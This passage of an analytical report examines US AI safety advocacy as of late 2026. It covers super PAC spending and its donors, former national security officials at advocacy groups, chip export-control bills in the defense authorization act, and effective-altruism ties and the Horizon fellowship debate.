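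The named donors come largely from AI companies. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists $1 million to the bipartisan super PAC from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and nearly as much from Peter Lofgren, who also works there. Anthropic staff gave about $3.2 million of the $4.9 million the PAC raised. Employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave smaller sums. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000 and told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending.

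Other observers see the network itself as industry spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic with OpenAI and Andreessen, and counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors for the midterms. Citation Needed describes Public First as funded mainly by Anthropic and reports that critics suspect the company of favoring rules that would suit its business.

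"Chiefly" looks too strong for the company's own gifts, which made up a quarter of what Public First Action had raised by June and less than two-fifths of the total after the July donation. Still, no other known donor has given nearly as much, and including donations from the company's employees would raise the share. A network that depends this much on one AI developer can't easily present itself as independent of the industry, even if it wants stricter rules than the rest of the industry does.

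### The November 2026 record

Public First says it spent $63 million on the midterms. Less than half of that appears in the public record as independent expenditures, which are payments for messages urging people to vote for or against a candidate. Transformer puts this spending at $18.5 million for the Democratic arm and $7.9 million for the Republican arm as of December 1, a total of $26.4 million.

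Some of the difference is probably spending on advertisements that praise lawmakers without asking for votes. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* describes one such campaign, which began with more than $7 million in advertisements featuring Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds. Nobody has published a breakdown of the $63 million.

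More than half of the $26.4 million went to Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Excluding that race, the Republican arm outspent the Democratic one by more than two to one. The table lists the main candidates whose results are on record.

| Candidate | Race | Spending by the two arms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D) | New York 12th, primary | $15.03 million for | Lost |
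| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina, House primary | $1.62 million for | Won |
| Gabe Evans (R) | Colorado 8th | $0.60 million against | Lost |
| Brian Poindexter (D) | Ohio 7th | $0.57 million for | Won |
| Bob Brooks (D) | Pennsylvania 7th | $0.26 million for | Won |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas 35th | $1.49 million for | Lost |
| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama 2nd | $0.96 million for | Lost |
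| Alexandra Mealer (R) | Texas 9th | $0.90 million for | Lost |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida 25th | $0.86 million for | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska, Senate | $0.26 million for | Won |

In the general election, the network spent about $1.4 million on three races where it got the result it wanted, all won by Democrats, and about $4.2 million on four Republicans who lost. Gage (2026) notes in *The AI Factions* that Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, and she warns against crediting money for wins in a wave year. The same caution applies to the losses, since Stewart's half of the partnership did badly mainly because Republicans in general did.

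Win rates are also a poor measure, because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. It won 41 of 48 races, with two still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count, while Public First won ten of 17. But Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races that Gage lists.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat Bores, but his loss is weak evidence of voters' views on AI policy because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. On election night, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026). The defeat also seems to have helped Public First Action raise money. The group took in $20 million in the last ten days of June, and its organizers told Axios that donors were reacting to the attacks on candidates who favor regulation. Brockman later backed out of a second $25 million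 gift to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested.

The network helped elect some legislators who already know the subject. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI laws in Colorado and California, are entering the House. Foushee promised after the election to regulate chatbots and seek federal standards for generative AI. It is impossible to tell whether she would have done so without $1.6 million of support, since she already co-chaired the House Democrats' commission on AI.

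Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress now fear angry voters more than they fear the industry's money. For example, both networks paid for ads supporting Donalds in Florida, where he was elected governor, and he publicly backed the state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors opposed.

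## Defense, intelligence and export-control alumni

Unlike a former aide, a former Pentagon official who approaches a congressional office may know nobody there and have no party label. But the official can claim to have worked on the kind of threat that AI safety groups warn about.

The "national security alumnus" code applies only to people who have worked in national security, not to everyone who makes security arguments. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, for example, makes such arguments but lists no national security alumni on its staff page.

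### Three hard cases

Rachel Hovde, ARI's policy director, came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department bureau that decides which chips American companies need a license to sell abroad. She belongs in this group even though few people would call Commerce a security agency.

The ARI analyst who once assisted the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party counts as a Hill veteran because of that job, even though the committee deals with security. Classifying aides by their committee's subject would make every former aide to the Armed Services committees a national security alumnus. The analyst also counts as a national security alumnus, but only because of an export-control job at a law firm.

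Stewart Baker, ARI's late adviser, easily fits the definition. He became an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security after working at the National Security Agency, according to Bracy in *Stewart Baker, outspoken voice on cybersecurity and national security law*. But ARI listed him only as an adviser, a role he also held at the National Security Institute (2026), and no longer lists him.

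Baker is also an example of why an adviser's record is a poor guide to a group's positions. He spent decades defending government surveillance, including the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that let officials with legal authority decode private messages, but readers can't infer ARI's views on AI from that.

### Who holds the jobs now

Most of the alumni work at ARI. On November 25, 2026, ARI listed Morgan Plummer, a former senior official in the Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, as its vice president of policy design and delivery. Jared Wilhelm, an associate policy director, is a retired Navy commander who ran operations for a squadron of large drones and headed the defense cooperation office at the US embassy in Uruguay. George Dougherty, once a deputy director at the Air Force Research Laboratory, is a non-resident fellow.

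Much of this experience comes from offices that help the military develop or adopt new technology. Nobody on the list reports a job at an intelligence agency, but according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Brad Carson*, Carson deployed to Iraq as an intelligence officer. ARI's staff can probably explain how the Pentagon buys AI better than they can explain how a terrorist might use it.

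Mark Beall has the most direct background in AI policy. The Institute for Security and Technology still listed him as president of the AI Policy Network in July 2026. After his Pentagon job, he co-founded Gladstone AI, a consulting firm, and co-wrote a report on the dangers of advanced AI that the State Department commissioned. He also ran Amazon's cloud programme for the defense industry, according to *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, a fundraising appeal by Starr, the network's chief operating officer.

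Hamza Chaudhry still led the Future of Life Institute's national security work in August 2026, according to his institute biography. He handles grants and contacts with the federal government on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, nuclear command and the security of computing hardware. An earlier institute biography also lists work on biological risks at the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Council on Foreign Relations. He knows the subject well, but neither of those two jobs counts here as defense, intelligence or export-control experience.

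### Which risks come first

Beall, a Pentagon veteran, broadly focuses on superintelligence, while Chaudhry, a civilian, focuses more on weapons. Starr describes the AI Policy Network's main concern as humanity losing control of AI systems, and the group's chosen remedies include data center security and transparency rules. Chaudhry's list of concerns starts with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. *Converging Risks*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the federation's joint work with his institute, which also covers biosecurity and cyber risks.

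The effect of hiring former officials is easier to see at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). In 2025, Plummer announced a defense and intelligence programme in ARI's *Beyond Export Controls*. The programme covers the danger that military AI will escalate a crisis, the limits on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's shortage of people who understand AI. These topics mainly concern how the US military should use AI, rather than terrorists, rogue systems or AI developers.

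Plummer said ARI started the programme because of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the more than 30 AI provisions in that year's defense bills. Without people who knew the Pentagon, ARI might still have followed those developments, but it would have had trouble running the programme.

The posts that accompany *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can’t Attract & Keep It*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), include one on the theft of model weights and another proposing tax incentives for AI security. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and a thief who copies them can run the system without paying to train it. This work suits a security audience because it treats the AI company as a victim to protect, whereas most safety proposals treat it as a source of danger.

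### Which committees they approach

The main target is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened through the NDAA. The Armed Services committees write the bill, so former defense officials have an obvious reason to meet with them.

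The Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees oversee chip export controls, and their leaders can object even when a chip measure is attached to the defense bill. On these measures, knowing export licensing is more useful than knowing the Pentagon, but only two people on ARI's list have that knowledge of licensing.

The AI Policy Network's outside lobbyists at Skyline Capitol concentrate on committees that deal with intelligence and surveillance, according to Legis1, a site that summarizes lobbying reports. Legis1 may have inferred this from the issues listed in the reports, since lobbyists don't have to name the committees they contact. It also counts $349,000 in lobbying through the third quarter of the network's first year, while Congress.wiki found $130,000 in a smaller set of filings.

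### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act in 2025. The bill would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers and show that no American orders were waiting before they could get licenses to sell the chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

Carson and Cass asked Congress in September 2025 to keep the GAIN AI Act in the defense bill (*Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*). Oren Cass founded American Compass, a conservative think tank. The letter is good evidence that ARI backed the act, but it doesn't show that anyone at ARI proposed or drafted it.

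Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made the practical argument that chips were scarce. Its *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* says that in late 2024 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had sold out one product line about a year ahead. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill. Some critics also doubted that chips were scarce. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* reports that an analyst named Triolo argued that strong demand for renting Nvidia chips in the cloud didn't show that the company couldn't supply new ones.

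The large AI developers mostly kept quiet about the bill. Chris MacKenzie of ARI told Transformer that they feared Nvidia would move them "to the back of the line" for chips, but he was guessing at their motives. Microsoft, a major Nvidia customer, did support the bill, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025).

In October, the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass a defense bill containing the measure, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version had nothing similar, so the two chambers had to negotiate whether to keep it. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was already working to remove it, and the White House legislative affairs office joined him in November, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). On December 3, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying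 Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had left the measure out of the bill.

ARI had a former Pentagon official as its president and a conservative co-signer, and it joined the side that won in the Senate. That side still lost once the White House sided with Nvidia, which suggests that a safety group's support had limited influence.

### The chip bills of 2026

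Banks tried again with the AI OVERWATCH Act. Under the House version, the Commerce Department would notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip licenses for China, and Congress could block a license by joint resolution. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version 42 to 2 in January 2026. The power to block licenses is limited because a joint resolution needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

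By November, the Senate's defense bill contained OVERWATCH and two related bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval the three bills needed to join the final package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package.

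| Bill | Main effect | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers come before buyers in China | Left out of the defense bill in 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congress reviews certain chip licenses | Approved for the final defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Cracks down on chip smuggling | Approved for the final defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Presses allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment | Approved for the final defense bill |

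It is hard to credit safety groups with the change. The White House, which had fought GAIN AI, suggested text for OVERWATCH and gave technical advice on MATCH without endorsing either bill. Democrats had just won control of Congress, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted the measures.

The scandal can't explain everything, because the 42 to 2 vote came ten months earlier and Banks had put OVERWATCH into the Senate bill in July. ARI's group of former defense officials also grew during 2026, but nothing connects that growth to the votes.

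### Do security credentials open Republican offices?

Many Republicans distrust regulation of business but make an exception for technology that could help China's military. A former Pentagon official can therefore present a rule on chips or data centers as protection from an adversary, and a Republican aide can support it without seeming to favor bigger government. ControlAI evidently believes something like this, since its 2026 job notice listed Republican members together with the national security community as the people it most wanted to reach.

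Most of the direct evidence comes from groups asking for money. Starr reports more than two dozen private events with key members of Congress in a year, each lasting one to three hours, and says the network's engagements were split about evenly between the parties. If that is right, the network has real access to Republicans, but no more than to Democrats. His example of Beall's access is a briefing for the House Democratic Caucus.

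Beall is also president of the AI Policy Institute, a polling group that shares several leaders with the network. According to Manifund's *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*, few people in Congress were discussing superintelligence at the start of 2025, but more than 30 members have since engaged with its risks in public without mocking them. The institute claims "substantial credit" for much of this change, citing Beall's testimony. No independent source supports the count or the institute's claim of credit. Members also hear about the subject from voters. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes a New Jersey coffee meeting where neighbors asked their congresswoman about machines that improve themselves.

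A fair test would compare how Republican offices respond to the same request from advocates with and without a security background, but no group has published one. Chaudhry, at least, has gained an audience among foreign policy hawks without having served in government. He discussed the risks of military AI on the Vandenberg Coalition's *Can We Make AI Safer?*, a podcast whose introduction also stresses keeping America's advantage over China.

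His institute has also found a way to draw on the authority of security officials without hiring them. It is helping to fund or run a survey of policymakers, military planners and technical experts on when AI might slip out of human control, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*. If the officials surveyed share his institute's concerns, it can cite their answers.

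### The case for racing China

A group that says America must stay ahead of China may win votes for a chip bill but make it harder to argue that American companies should slow down. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2025) promoted GAIN AI as a way to "beat China" in the AI race. In his statement after the Senate vote, Carson also spoke of keeping the United States ahead on AI development. An opponent of safety testing could quote either statement and add that tests take time.

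GAIN AI had a more direct problem, because putting American customers first would have sent scarce chips to American AI developers, whose systems ARI worries about. The Chip Security Act has less of this problem, since stopping smugglers mostly denies chips to China.

Opponents of chip controls also make security arguments. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to regulate satellites like weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts, and he expects chip buyers to do the same. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that the bill would speed up China's AI ambitions. Both pieces oppose the controls on the grounds that America should win the AI race.

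Some people in AI safety fear that export controls could cause a war. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned that an attempt to strangle China's AI progress might lead China to seize Taiwan's chip factories, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. His strategy still includes staying ahead of China, so he treats competition as unavoidable and tries to limit how dangerous it becomes.

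Beall answers that the United States can compete and take precautions at once. *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025) combines export controls and faster military adoption of AI with greater openness between government and industry and diplomacy with China. He also described the gap in understanding between Silicon Valley and Washington as a greater threat than any foreign adversary. Another common reply is that a longer lead gives America time to be careful. That works only if the government makes companies use the time for safety, which none of the four chip bills would do.

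Security credentials can also support calls for restraint. Before the House Armed Services Committee took up the 2026 defense bill, Carson, Beall and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI asked Congress to require a human decision before an AI-enabled weapon engages a target. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight*, they wanted the operator to have enough time and information to exercise real judgment. Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, went further and signed a statement promoted by the Future of Life Institute that opposes building superintelligence for now. She is not on the institute's staff.

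The weapons letter's proposals would limit how the military uses AI and leave companies free to build more powerful systems. A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal safety standards for the most powerful models. Its sponsors are a Democrat and a Republican, but one sponsor was still circulating a revised outline in late November, when the chip bills were close to being added to the defense package.

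## People who came through effective altruism

People who came to AI safety through effective altruism (EA) have a growing incentive to leave it out of their biographies, while former aides and Pentagon officials list their old jobs first. According to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026), a memo circulating in the White House in September 2026 attacked the movement as alarmist and "globalist". Official Defense Department accounts have posted slogans such as "Americanism, not effective altruism".

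Calling someone an effective altruist can mean that they hold EA views, once led an EA group, trained in a programme that EA donors pay for, or work for a group those donors fund. Many people have only one of these ties.

### Four ties that critics run together

Shared views are the hardest tie to EA to establish. EA has no leader or spokesperson, and a participant at its New York conference in October 2026 called it "values-based" rather than "identity-based", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he is not part of it. His sister is married to his former roommate Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, one of the movement's first organizations, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*. Neither his statement nor these relationships settle what Amodei believes. A person's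 own statement is better evidence than their relationships, though people also have reasons to disown an unpopular label.

Leading an EA group is much easier to document, and it shows commitment at the time, though a student organizer may have done it many years ago. Training is weaker evidence of belief because the programmes also recruit outside the movement. Employment is the weakest evidence, so the code "EA-trained" excludes it. For example, RAND, a large research institute that works mainly for the government, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023, but that is little reason to think its staff are effective altruists.

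Critics often treat weaker ties to EA as if they were strong. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* links two leaders of a fellowship programme to EA "through their previous work" at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. The article ties CSET to EA through its founder, Jason Matheny, who, it reports, has been called a "luminary in the effective altruist community". Having worked at a think tank he founded doesn't show what the two leaders believe.

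*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, links Encode to effective altruism (EA) through two of Encode's donors. It links Steven Adler, who helps lead the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, to EA partly through the founder of a place where he used to work. The evidence on his colleague Page Hedley is better because it concerns Hedley's own actions, though they were a decade ago. Hedley created an account on EA's online forum in 2015 and gave a talk at an EA conference in 2016.

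### Eric Gastfriend and Daniel Colson

Gastfriend of ARI and Colson of the AI Policy Institute both count as EA-trained because of their student organizing. Matsakis found Colson's student role in a speaker biography from 2016, published seven years before he started the institute. By 2023, Gastfriend had also run a telehealth company for addiction treatment with his father, and Colson had founded a cryptocurrency startup and a company that matched people with personal assistants.

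| Tie to EA | Gastfriend | Colson | A Horizon fellow in a Senate office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds EA views | Not on record | Not on record; keeping his distance by 2023 | Varies |
| Led an EA group | Co-founded Harvard's | Co-directed a project to start groups at every college | Not implied |
| Trained in a programme EA donors pay for | None on record | None on record | Yes |
| Works for a group EA donors fund | Paid for ARI himself in October 2023; Open Philanthropy also made it a grant | Unknown, because the first donors were anonymous | No, works for the senator |

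Gastfriend's case shows that someone can have a background in effective altruism without depending on its donors. He had led an EA group, but he paid ARI's bills himself before Open Philanthropy's $3 million grant gave the organization a financial tie to the movement.

Colson's case is harder because he was trying to distance himself from the movement. He may have changed his mind about it, or he may have kept his opinions and dropped a name that had become embarrassing after Sam Bankman-Fried's arrest. Matsakis does not say which, and an outsider could not tell the difference.

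Colson told Semafor in August 2023 that his institute focused mainly on superintelligence, which he thought could destabilize the world if people managed it badly. Many effective altruists share this concern, but so do plenty of people with no connection to the movement. Matsakis placed Colson's institute in the same "broad ideological tradition" as others worried about AI displacing humans. That is a fair description of the institute's ideas, whether or not Colson still considered himself an effective altruist.

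He got meetings in Congress despite the connection. About two months after its launch, the AI Policy Institute said it had already met with two dozen lawmakers.

### From a first course to a policy job

Gastfriend and Colson organized students before AI policy was much of a career. People starting now can follow a more established route, which usually begins with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs free online courses in which small groups read about AI risk and discuss the readings with a facilitator. People can take one alongside a job to find out whether the subject holds their interest.

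The next step is a research programme such as MATS, which pairs each participant with an experienced researcher for a few months, mostly on technical problems but sometimes on policy. GovAI, a research organization that began at Oxford, runs a similar programme in Washington. Its fellows each spent June to August 2026 on an AI governance project under a supervisor, and some were working in a field entirely new to them, according to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). A participant typically leaves with a piece of written work and a senior person who can vouch for them.

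The last step is a placement fellowship, which pays the person's salary while they work in a government office or think tank. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, runs the best-known one in AI policy.

In April 2025, Horizon also started the Career Accelerator, a part-time remote programme for people who are not ready to apply. It offers mentoring, help with job applications, and grants of up to $100,000 per person. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, reports 45 participants in the second cohort and 15 approved grants. Horizon wanted to expand to between 100 and 150 participants a year.

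People can take these steps in any order and skip some. Horizon accepts "deep self-study" as evidence of expertise, and it advertises both within the movement and well outside it. EA's opportunities board listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under AI safety and biosecurity, and *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?* appeared in 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI gather. In 2026 a Horizon Fellowship notice appeared on a Rutgers University jobs board, and Binghamton University sent the call to its students. A graduate could find Horizon through a campus careers office, never meet an effective altruist, and still be coded as EA-trained, because the code is based on the donors who set up the programme.

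### The Horizon Institute for Public Service

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, has a doctorate in political science and worked briefly as a contractor for OpenAI before helping to launch CSET. When he helped with hiring there in 2019, many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. He considered them risky hires, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he thought government was losing good people this way, and that there were few programmes he could send such applicants to.

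Open Philanthropy agreed to try a fellowship. Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity, so Open Philanthropy housed the project at first and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Horizon then became a separate organization and spent $2.66 million in its first year. Its early supporters also included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

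It is hard to tell how much Horizon still depends on EA donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another 46% came from the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from donors not named in the filings, so the share from EA donors could be anywhere from well under half to a large majority. Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, a site for grant seekers.

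According to Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, reposted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. They do not need policy experience, but competitive applicants can show that they know their technology.

Accepted fellows train remotely and part-time for about ten weeks between January and March. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos, then meet for a weekend in Washington. In April and May they look for a host. Fellows choose which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and prepares them for interviews. Horizon says nearly all fellows find a match, and most get several offers.

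Horizon pays the salary once the placement starts. Junior fellows earn $78,000 a year, fellows $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000, with another $17,000 in place of benefits. In 2023, most fellows earned $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000. Junior fellows stay for six months and can work only at think tanks. Other fellows stay for a year, and a second term is possible.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed fellows with hosts including the Commerce and State departments, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and early 2026, according to its *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. That summer, it said it had a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni.

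Horizon reports that more than 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government. An earlier assessment, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, gave a figure of 100% when the institute had placed just over 50 people. Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to the donors it advises, but it interviewed fellows and outsiders. Horizon's call gives no figure for how many alumni joined advocacy groups, and its examples are all in government.

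Horizon fellows are therefore a different group from the staff of ARI or ControlAI. A fellow in a Senate office works for the senator and is one of the people lobbyists come to see. Fellows at think tanks write and give briefings. The fellowship does not employ fellows to ask Congress for votes, so it would be inaccurate to count them as lobbyists for AI safety. Whether their presence helps the lobbyists became a public question in October 2023.

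### What Politico reported

That month Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found that Open Philanthropy, through Horizon, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were then Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's chief partners on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to get a license to build advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

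According to an Open Philanthropy web page, the fellows would take part in "drafting legislation" and in educating members of Congress. Photographs showed at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI in September.

Politico asked the offices what their fellows did. Heinrich's said that senior aides always supervised its fellow. Young's said that its fellow worked mostly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's did not reply. The reporting established that the fellows had unusually good access, but not that any of them had changed a bill.

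The selection of fellows was also disputed. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also wrote that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's later web page dropped the reference to shared interests. The first cohort may well have leaned toward the funder's concerns even without screening for beliefs.

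There is little later evidence of what fellows think. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that the fellows hold a wide range of views and that some are skeptical of EA. The newspaper also noted that some had published essays against the movement's apocalyptic arguments about AI.

### The conflict-of-interest objection

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought the arrangement was improper regardless of how the fellows behaved. He told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where the organization paying them has specific policy interests, or draft laws or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. He described the result as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021.

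That phrase overstates the facts, since the money came from a grantmaker and most fellows are not known to have come from AI companies. Moskovitz said he would put any return on his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy. It was also unclear which rules would have raised the value of those shares. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden those same companies. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licensing that June.

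Zwetsloot answered that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices and was by then independent of Open Philanthropy. He did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. A month later he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

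This deals with donors who try to give orders, but Stretton's objection applies even when they don't. A donor who wants Congress to pay more attention to AI and biosecurity gets some of that by paying for people who know about those subjects, whatever they conclude. The offices say senior aides supervise the fellows. But offices take fellows because nobody on staff knows the subject, so those aides may not be able to tell when the advice is slanted.

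Still, Stretton's rule would exclude much more than Horizon. Both Zwetsloot and Levine pointed to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which also put outside experts in congressional offices. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that TechCongress, a nonprofit, has placed 140 technologists and that its founder modeled it on a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation fellowship for health professionals. That foundation is devoted to health and has interests in health policy, and the scientific societies that sponsor many of the AAAS fellows in Congress have interests in research budgets. If those fellowships are acceptable, the case against Horizon has to rest on something more specific, such as Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic or the small number of people in Congress who could contradict an AI fellow.

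The comparison is also less independent than it looks, because Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress's foundation and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's database of nonprofit grants (*HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*).

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, suggested the milder remedy of fully disclosing where the fellows come from. He compared Horizon to a hypothetical foundation that placed foreign policy experts in Congress on behalf of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee. With disclosure, offices could still accept the help, and everyone else could judge it. Horizon already published its fellows' biographies, which is how Politico learned of the fellow from OpenAI. But readers of those biographies would not necessarily have known who paid for the programme.

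### Recruiting on the right

In 2023, critics mostly worried that EA money would distract Congress from bias, privacy and other present harms, and that it would help the big AI companies. By 2026, the loudest critics were Republicans who accused the movement of holding those companies back.

Horizon was by then well established in Republican offices. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows placed with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats, and it listed the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, among the hosts. One of the Republicans with a fellow was Jim Banks, the sponsor of the GAIN AI Act on chip exports. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Horizon's profiles describe a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who supported export controls and another who studied them at the Commerce Department.

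Conservatives have also started to train their own people. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that has hosted Horizon fellows, sees a shortage of technical talent "especially on the right". Congressional aides come to him because their boss wants to do something on AI but has given them no further direction. The foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship teaches AI policy to mid-career staff from Congress and the administration, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. The foundation also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners and trips to meet AI companies in San Francisco.

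Horizon takes people who know the technology and teaches them how government works. The conservative fellowship avoids part of Stretton's objection because it teaches people who already work in government about AI. But a short course can't make them engineers, and whoever designs it still decides what they learn.

Horizon has also shifted somewhat toward experienced recruits. For its 2027 cohort, it added a senior level for people who typically have at least 12 years of work experience. A separate Rapid Response Fellowship puts people with government or policy experience into executive branch offices as quickly as possible.

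The White House's hostility makes those executive-branch placements awkward. Horizon still lists the Pentagon, whose accounts posted slogans against EA, among the places its fellows have worked. No source shows that an agency has turned a fellow away because of this hostility.

Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will control the committees and most committee hiring by the time the next Horizon cohort looks for hosts in April. Horizon's ties to Republicans will be less useful in Congress for at least two years.

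Some people on the right want Congress to stop relying on fellowships. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks fellowships are broadly good but asks why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise when it could hire its own. In the 1990s Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which used to give it such advice. Zwetsloot agrees with Kosar on this, and said in 2023 that he hoped programmes like his would become unnecessary.

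### Technical skill, short grants and little political practice

These recruits mainly offered Washington technical knowledge. Someone who has built AI models can judge a company's claims about its own models more easily than an aide who has a dozen other subjects to cover. Congressional offices evidently found this useful, since several kept their fellows on after the fellowship money ended.

They were also willing to take temporary or unpaid work. A Horizon placement lasts six months or a year and may not be renewed. Career Accelerator grants are temporary by design, and the Center for AI Policy's founders began as volunteers. Zwetsloot said he had to select for people who would accept public-sector pay in the long run, because a higher stipend would attract those who planned to leave. This willingness let the field grow quickly on a few donors' money, but it also favored people who could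 manage without a secure income.

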